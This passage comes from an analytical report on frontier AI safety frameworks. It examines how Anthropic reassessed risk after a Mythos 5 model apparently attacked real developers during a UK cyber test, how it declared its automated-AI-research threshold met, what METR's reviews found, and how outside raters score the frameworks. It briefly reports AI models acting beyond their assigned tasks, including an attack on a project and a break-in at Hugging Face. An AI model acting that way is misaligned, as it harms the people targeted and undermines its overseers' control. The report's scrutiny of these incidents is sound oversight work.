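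As part of the same claim, Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely from use outside the company than from internal use. AISI rightly stressed that its test conditions don't reflect how the public uses frontier models. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* points out that Anthropic's invited partners also get Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledged this in August when it said it was writing safety practices for those partners.

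The "low" rating may still be right. A rejected code change is far less serious than a catastrophe, and Anthropic found no sign in the other four incidents that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task. Anthropic might reasonably have kept the rating after reviewing the eight claims again, but readers can't tell whether it reviewed them.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on October 20 in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not check the argument against transcripts of the attack. By early September, Anthropic had agreed to give METR much wider access for a separate investigation of its four incidents, and AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR.

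### Whether the special assessment counts

Anthropic conducted its October assessment voluntarily, because none of the Responsible Scaling Policy's triggers applied. Neither off-cycle rule covered the case, since Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and had already published an analysis of its risks. The policy therefore set no requirements for what the assessment had to cover.

Anthropic has published a risk document between Risk Reports before, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, which sets out a threat model and specific ways the model could cause severe harm. The October assessment is organized around the nine transcripts and what they show about the model's alignment. It could still have served as a formal reassessment if Anthropic had named the August judgment and said whether the new evidence changed it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have withdrawn, revised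 or reaffirmed its "low" rating in light of the incident, there or elsewhere.

This is therefore a case of forward application, though an unusually thorough one. Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and suspended riskier parts of those models' reinforcement learning for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to keep models off the internet by default, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs in real time. Its pre-release tests include a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. It also publicly corrected its account of a released model's behavior, which OpenAI did not do for Sol after the Hugging Face break-in.

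The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, about six and a half months after the attack, will have to cover Mythos 5 if the model is still available. Anthropic has promised to say more in that report about its cybersecurity defenses, but this falls short of a promise to revisit the misalignment argument. If Mythos 5 had attacked the project two weeks earlier, the incident would have fallen within the period covered by the August report, and Anthropic would probably have had to address it then.

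## Anthropic's automated AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic changed one of its determinations between Risk Reports in 2026. In its August report, it wrote that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. On November 10, 88 days later, it told prospective investors in a revised paragraph of a stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

### What has to double

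The threshold covers AI that can automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, because it thinks models are probably strongest in this field and faster AI research could quickly lead to the dangers in all the other fields.

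Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also consider it met if AI progress undergoes a "dramatic acceleration", for which the current policy sets three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
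- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Progress compounds, so doubling its rate squares a year's gain instead of doubling it. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company progressing at double the rate would fit two normal years into one and achieve an 81-fold scale-up (9 × 9). An 18-fold scale-up in a year, twice the normal gain, would require only about 1.3 times the normal rate.

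More generally, a year at *k* times the normal rate multiplies effective compute by 9 to the power *k*.

| Rate compared with normal | Effective scale-up in a year | Algorithmic gain needed if compute still triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| 1.5 | 27-fold | 9-fold |
| 1.9 | 65-fold | 22-fold |
| 2 | 81-fold | 27-fold |
| 3 | 729-fold | 243-fold |

If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve 27-fold in a year, which would normally take three years.

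Anthropic also points out that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress requires speeding up researchers' labor by roughly four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times for a company that has kept up the faster pace for several months, because researchers use up the easy ideas first and each new one takes more work. In her simple model, labor and the compute for experiments matter equally, so tripling the rate of algorithmic progress with the same compute takes nine times the labor.

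These numbers are very uncertain, as Cotra says, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. If she is roughly right, a company could use AI to make every researcher three times as fast and still be below the threshold.

### The rewordings of April and July

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026. The text in force since July is stricter.

| | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
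|---|---|---|
| What the new rate must be double | "the rate we'd expect" without significant AI contributions | That rate and "the fastest rate of extended progress" observed without them |
| What happens if the trend continues | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) already contained the 81-fold example and the warning about productivity. The example and warning made the threshold harder to meet than it would have been if it meant twice as much work per researcher, as some readers may have assumed, but for other readers they only settled what to measure.

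The later changes can only make the threshold harder to meet. If Anthropic expected its models to gain 10 points a year on some index without AI's help, and their fastest sustained gain without it was 14, the April wording would require a gain of 20 points a year and the July wording 28. The change from "could" to "seems likely" also requires stronger evidence that the acceleration will be self-reinforcing.

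An outsider with the data could check the past rate, but the rate Anthropic would expect without AI is a guess about a hypothetical version of the company.

Judging by the wording, Anthropic probably added the comparison with past progress to avoid mistaking an ordinary technical advance for automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the change to reasoning models. A company that measured its progress only against its older, lower expectations might declare a doubling that had little to do with AI doing research.

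The less charitable explanation is that Anthropic changed the threshold because it expected to cross it. METR later thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold as of July 15, and the stricter wording was in force a week before that date. But Anthropic declared the stricter version met four months later, which would be odd if it had changed the wording to avoid ever making that declaration.

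### The February judgment

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evidence, most of it unpublished, included internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

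METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and thought it inadequate because the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions unreliably. More importantly, METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI would speed up research substantially well before it could automate all of it, which is roughly what happened over the following months.

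METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including from METR's own tests. METR published an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The review seems to have led Anthropic to improve its argument, but the determination stayed the same.

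### The August report and its private version

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating for automated research as still "low", but held with noticeably less conviction because the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. New models were all scoring near the maximum, so the tests could no longer show how much better the latest one was, and Anthropic had to rely more on signs that its research as a whole was speeding up. METR described the February rating as "very low", so the rating may have risen between February and August.

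Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 had other causes, but believed that AI had become a key reason the faster pace continued.

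Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under a factor of two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

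"Less than 2" is a true but misleading description of 1.97. Someone who read only the public report would have thought that Anthropic had some room left before the threshold. In the policy's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold scale-up, which is far smaller than any plausible measurement error. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

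The private wording would also have mattered more before February 2026, when Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. A company can't show that if it thinks it has plausibly exceeded the threshold. Under version 3, Anthropic could weigh the evidence and conclude that it had probably not met the threshold.

### METR's two November reports

METR published two reports on November 5. One reviewed the August argument. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how fast Anthropic's AI R&D was progressing by October.

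Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had people inside Anthropic from August 12 until October 29, roughly the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Few outsiders have had this much access to an AI company. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

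METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Estimate | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
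| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration is not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The public numbers alone don't show that progress has doubled.

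METR relied on more than the public numbers. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

The 80% matters because Anthropic's threshold, read literally, requires AI's contribution alone to double the rate of progress. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the rate without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI is multiplying it by only about 1.6. With the same 80% share, Anthropic would need to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to meet the threshold. METR's central estimates fall short of that, although its upper estimate of 3 would be enough.

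Cotra, by contrast, concludes from the same report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She compares today's rate of progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much, and notes that METR found the rate had about doubled, mostly because of AI. Hers is the more natural reading of METR's headline, but the policy requires progress to be double both rates, and she deals mainly with the past one. People who accept all the same numbers can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

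METR was more cautious about July 15, the date the August report covers. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed what METR calls the "early warning threshold" by then, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not. METR was firmer in its criticism that Anthropic had publicly understated the acceleration.

### The missing evidence

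Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's reports, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation was that the confidential details it removed could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say that redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The items it couldn't discuss include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

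Anthropic's reason for the redactions is legitimate. Publishing a description of what speeds up AI research would also show people how to speed it up, which could worsen the problem the threshold is meant to catch. But the redactions leave the public to take METR's word for most of the argument, which METR regretted. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so it may have held back some criticism. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

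Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary for it, though he would have liked fewer. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. He wasn't surprised by the result, since Anthropic's own estimates had been rising for weeks, from at least 1.5 times in one system card to about 1.7 times in another, and he hadn't expected it to surprise others, including METR's staff.

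### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company changed the relevant paragraph.

| Date (2026) | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | Original filing | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
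| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

In the last version, Anthropic also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but it kept the admission that it had once recognized an acceleration too late. That admission, which Anthropic made public itself, may be the most important sentence in the filings because the company's policy depends on noticing acceleration.

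### How Anthropic met the threshold without a model that did

Anthropic based its determination on its forecasts for future models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, not on anything it had seen current models do. It could therefore declare the threshold met even though it had concluded, in a system card dated the day before, that its newest model did not meet it.

The system card covers only Mythos 5.2. Anthropic wrote in it that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff, so the model had not met the threshold that way. A dramatic acceleration, which would also meet the threshold, happens across a company over several models, and the policy lets Anthropic declare one as soon as it expects the doubling. For example, if progress had reached 1.9 times the baseline by October and Anthropic forecast 2.3 times by the spring, the company could properly declare the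 threshold met even though no existing model had brought about a doubling.

There is a good argument for counting expectations. Benchmark trends reflect the pace of research when a company built its latest models, which may have been months ago, and Anthropic conceded in the filing that much of its evidence comes from "lagging indicators". A company that waits for the trend to prove a doubling will respond after research has already sped up.

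Outsiders cannot check what a company expects. METR examined acceleration that had already appeared in the data, and even then most of its evidence stayed private. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A company with the same data could have said that it did not expect a doubling yet, and outsiders would have been no better able to check that statement.

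### What the determination required

It didn't require Anthropic to stop or slow anything. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to do the following:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on securing its systems against the best-resourced attackers in the world
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behavior by people or models
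- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal workings
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties together
- report on all this in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one outside expert

The policy's threshold table gives no dates for these. Anthropic had met the jailbreak goal in October, at least for its biological classifiers, and METR was already reviewing its reports. Being over the threshold therefore changed less in practice than the word "threshold" suggests.

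Anthropic also recommends far more demanding measures for the whole industry at this point. It says a developer should be able to argue strongly that neither a leading state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

The determination leaves unclear whether Anthropic must now obtain an outside review. The policy requires one if the public report is heavily redacted and Anthropic has concluded that a model has crossed this threshold. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to match its definition of "highly capable" models, which the review rules cover. But it has declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model meets it, so on a strict reading the requirement may not yet apply. The text allows that reading, though it would be strange for Anthropic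 to adopt it after voluntarily giving METR access.

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that more reports would follow. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed Anthropic's safety publications but didn't read stock-market filings could have missed the news.

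### Why Anthropic changed its answer

The documents show the order of events but not the cause. By the summer, Anthropic's data indicated that it was close to the threshold, and its published estimates rose through the autumn. METR finished its work at the company on October 29. On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. METR published its findings on November 5, and Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold.

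Anthropic probably based its reassessment mainly on internal data. The private August report already contained the figure that METR used to challenge the public report, so Anthropic didn't need METR to tell it how close it was to the threshold. Anthropic's stated reason, its forecasts and overall rate of progress, also suggests that it relied on its own data.

METR probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep saying that it had not reached the threshold. Anthropic had to read the reports before publication to redact them, so it knew that an outside group with inside access was about to say the threshold had plausibly been passed. Telling investors otherwise just afterward would have looked bad. But Anthropic didn't adopt METR's argument. METR's doubts were about acceleration that had already happened by July, while Anthropic based its determination on what it expected next, so it never had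 to say whether its August judgment was wrong.

Disclosure law is the best explanation for when and where the announcement appeared, though this is an inference, since Anthropic hasn't said why it chose that week. New shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its prospectus. The Responsible Scaling Policy set no deadline for this determination before the next Risk Report in February, so Anthropic could have waited. It instead revised the paragraph twice in fifteen days and published the result in the prospectus, the one document where outdated information carried a serious legal risk.

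Anthropic's incentives for reporting that it had met the threshold were also unusual. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in the original filing as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. An investor could therefore take such a report as evidence that the plan was working, even though a safety researcher would find it alarming. This made it easier to admit than a failed biological safeguard, for example.

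On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly urged the industry to slow down, while METR was still examining how much his own company had sped up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic didn't immediately comment on METR's findings. Amodei's position may be consistent with his company's conduct, since Anthropic has argued all along that slowing down works only if everyone does it. But after its most serious finding so far about its own research, the company promised further reports and announced no change of pace.

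The November determination only just counts as a formal reassessment. Anthropic publicly changed its answer on a named threshold between Risk Reports and cited its rate of progress as a reason, but it did not revise its August judgment about its July models.

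## How outside reviewers compare and rate these provisions

Most outside reviewers rated these frameworks before the main events of 2026. They mostly judged how well each company had written its rules rather than how it responded to new evidence.

Three comparisons cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. METR surveys which common elements each company's framework contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel graded nine companies on their overall safety practices and graded their frameworks separately.

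| | METR | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | METR | Four SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Criteria | Nine common elements | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators in six areas |
| Scale | Present or absent | 0% to 100% | A+ to F |
| Date | December 2025 | December 2025, revised March 2026 | Evidence up to June 3, 2026 |
| Anthropic's version | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
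| OpenAI's version | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google's version | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

METR's survey marks all nine elements as present in all three frameworks, so it doesn't distinguish between the three companies. One element is how often a company tests its models. Anthropic and Google get the same mark for it, although at the time Anthropic's policy set fixed intervals and Google's no longer did. METR also counts intentions, defining accountability as "intentions to implement" oversight, and all twelve companies in the survey qualify. Its element on updates covers revising the framework, not reopening a judgment on a model. METR doesn't present these marks as ratings, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page, which links to the documents, states that listing a framework doesn't endorse it.

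### Scores on the closest items

Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and "we may consider" is supposed to score lower than "we will". These are some of the scores that bear on reassessment and accountability:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
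|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 20% |
| Risk treatment, including monitoring after release | 41% | 38% | 27% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 11% |
| Sharing the results of evaluations | 77% | 64% | 43% |
| Outside audit | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| A dedicated executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic got 100% for how often it tested its models, as the only company to specify both a time interval and an increase in compute.

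The Future of Life Institute's panel put the companies in the same order. It gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+ and Google's a C. Reviewers praised Anthropic's framework for its detail, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its outside reviews. They criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group, and Google for not making clear who decides.

The panel also graded "governance and accountability", giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google a C-. Three of the four indicators are about whistleblowing and the fourth is about the company's legal structure, so these grades are a poor guide to who decides on a trigger.

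The panel may not have given reassessment much thought. The evidence sheet it received has an entry on continuous monitoring for each company. Anthropic's describes the periodic Risk Reports, and Google's quotes the test for new versions and the clause on updates after release. OpenAI's describes only pre-deployment tests and reports, and leaves out the promise to review safeguards that are "not working as expected". The index makes four main recommendations each to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and none is about reassessing a released model.

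### Checking one score against the clause

One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work. Its three parts cover the company's own monitoring, outside vetting of that monitoring, and outside repetition of the company's safeguard tests. The first part is the closest any rater comes to scoring a reassessment trigger.

| | Most relevant clause | Score for own monitoring |
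|---|---|---|
| Google 3.0 | Safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | 75% |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Anthropic must describe in advance the evidence of normal operation, and review performance "on a reasonable cadence" | Probably 50% |
| OpenAI 2 | OpenAI will review its safeguards on "reasonable evidence" that they are "not working as expected" | Probably 50% |

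The 50% monitoring scores for Anthropic and OpenAI are inferred from their other scores. Each company scored 43% overall on the criterion. Anthropic got 25% for outside vetting and 50% for outside repetition, while OpenAI got 50% for vetting and 25% for repetition. If monitoring carries 40% of the weight and each of the other parts 30%, a monitoring score of 50% gives either company (0.4 × 50) + (0.3 × 25) + (0.3 × 50) = 42.5%, which rounds to 43%. Whatever their exact monitoring scores, both were below Google's, which was the highest of the twelve companies.

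Google's lead is hard to defend, because its clause only permits an update, while the other two companies' clauses require a review. Stelling and colleagues treat Google's phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" as the best wording in the industry, but elsewhere in the same study they quote it as an example of the discretionary phrasing that put Google below Meta overall.

The reviewers explain that Google refers most explicitly to monitoring its mitigations. In Google's favor, its clause mentions updating the safety case, whereas Anthropic never promised to reopen its Safeguards Report. But a score of 75% is supposed to mean that only minor gaps remain, and the clause leaves open whether Google has to do anything at all, which is a larger gap than that.

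Stelling and colleagues lowered the score for version 3.0 because it changed "will" to "may" for safety cases and dropped a list of evidence that included misuse incidents and continued testing. Version 2.0 must have scored at least 90%, since that is the next step up on their scale.

Google scores lower than Anthropic and OpenAI on the criterion as a whole because it received no credit for outside vetting. The total score is therefore more sensible than the score for the part that most directly concerns reassessment.

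### Text or conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks. SaferAI's 2024 ratings had also counted system cards and research papers, but the team stopped because companies publish very different amounts and a paper may describe something a company did only once. Scoring only the frameworks makes the comparison fairer but excludes some of the best evidence. No company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic's prediction about how often public jailbreaks would be available earned no credit because it was in a separate report.

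The researchers looked only at what companies had written, although the rubric uses the word "implementation". A company could therefore score well by promising a process and then running it badly, or not at all. Readers can easily miss this limit. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), for example, said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary fashion.

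Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for both its board's safety committee and its Safety Advisory Group, but AI Lab Watch expects neither body to object successfully. Both could be right, because the scores concern the bodies' powers on paper and the prediction concerns whether anyone will use them. This difference may partly explain why the AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard, which covers much more than frameworks, ranked Google (21%) above OpenAI (17%), the reverse of SaferAI's order.

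Raters also disagree about how firm a promise has to be to count. METR lists version 3.0 of Google's framework as including conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues scored the same version's policy on halting at 25% or less. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who worked from version 3.1, thought Google had in effect abandoned its earlier commitment to pause.

The choice of standard matters at least as much. In an early academic comparison, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 15 researchers score companies against 42 practices on a British government list, and no company met more than 82% of them. The highest score SaferAI gave is 34%. The gap reflects different standards rather than a decline in safety, since the British list came from a government document about AI, while SaferAI's criteria require what regulators expect of a nuclear plant.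 Stelling and colleagues accept that their standard is aspirational, but they also calculate that a company could reach 51% just by copying the best clause from each of its peers.

### How much weight the grades can bear

Small differences in scores mean very little. Stelling and colleagues give OpenAI 35% for governance in their results table and 39% in their discussion, so Anthropic's one-point overall lead is not meaningful. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI an overall score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+.

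Grades can also change without any change to the text. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave OpenAI's framework a C in its summer 2025 edition and a C+ that winter, although OpenAI had not changed the text. Google's grade rose from D+ to C+ over the same months. During that time, Google published version 3.0 of its framework, which Stelling and colleagues marked down on several criteria. Reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, not every reviewer grades every area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of an A and a D.

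The ratings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute aren't fully independent. The institute based its framework indicators and part of its evidence on SaferAI's work, though its own panel did the grading. Both rank Google last of the three companies, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent ratings would be. It's still fairly convincing on the question of who decides, because anyone can check that Google's framework doesn't name a decision-maker.

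Each rater also has connections to the companies or disputes it covers. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking. METR has worked with all three companies on pilot risk assessments and received access to models from them. The Future of Life Institute's panel includes the founder of Encode, which criticized OpenAI in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. These connections are a reason to prefer ratings published with their reasoning, though they don't show that any score is wrong. Stelling and colleagues do best here, giving a quotation and an explanation for each of their 780 scores.

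The Future of Life Institute sent companies 35 questions in April 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all replied. The institute published the replies and gave them to the panel, but it can't verify the companies' answers.

### Scores that outlived the rules

Anthropic's 100% score for testing frequency is based on a rule that Version 3.0 dropped before Stelling and colleagues revised their study. They note that their scores don't reflect the change. Anthropic's score for monitoring safeguards, probably 50%, is outdated for the same reason. The new Risk Reports would not necessarily earn similar marks, since they guarantee a published assessment but not new tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026.

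The index was slightly out of date too. Its evidence sheet covers version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.3, which reworded both triggers that apply between Risk Reports, took effect eight days before the evidence cutoff. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards, which are reviewed every few years. By contrast, Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, so a rater who takes six months to score a framework carefully will often finish after a newer version has replaced it.

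OpenAI's scores have aged better, but only because OpenAI hasn't yet published its promised rewrite.

When a company revises its framework, raters must also decide whether to compare the new version with an ideal or with the company's earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that companies had weakened their commitments. One panelist wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet the panel's grade for Anthropic's framework rose from C+ to B-. The two judgments are consistent because the panel grades against a fixed standard, and the new policy is more detailed and provides for more outside review. But the grade alone doesn't show that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

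### What nobody has counted

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) criticized companies for lacking "clearly defined mitigation triggers". None of these raters has published how often a company's triggers were met, how often it reopened a determination, or how long that took. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

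The index has one new indicator that comes close to measuring reassessment in practice. It covers major safety incidents and how companies responded to them, but not whether they revisited earlier judgments. The panel's evidence also ended in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the British test incident, Anthropic's August corrections and its November announcement on automated research.

To measure how quickly a company reassesses its judgment after new evidence, reviewers would need to know when the company learned of the evidence and when it decided whether its earlier judgment still held. The first date is often private, and the second may not exist because the company may never have reopened the question.

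The Future of Life Institute could ask for both in its next survey, which already has nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The answers would need careful interpretation, because a company that reopened ten determinations in a year might be unusually honest or might have made the original ones carelessly.
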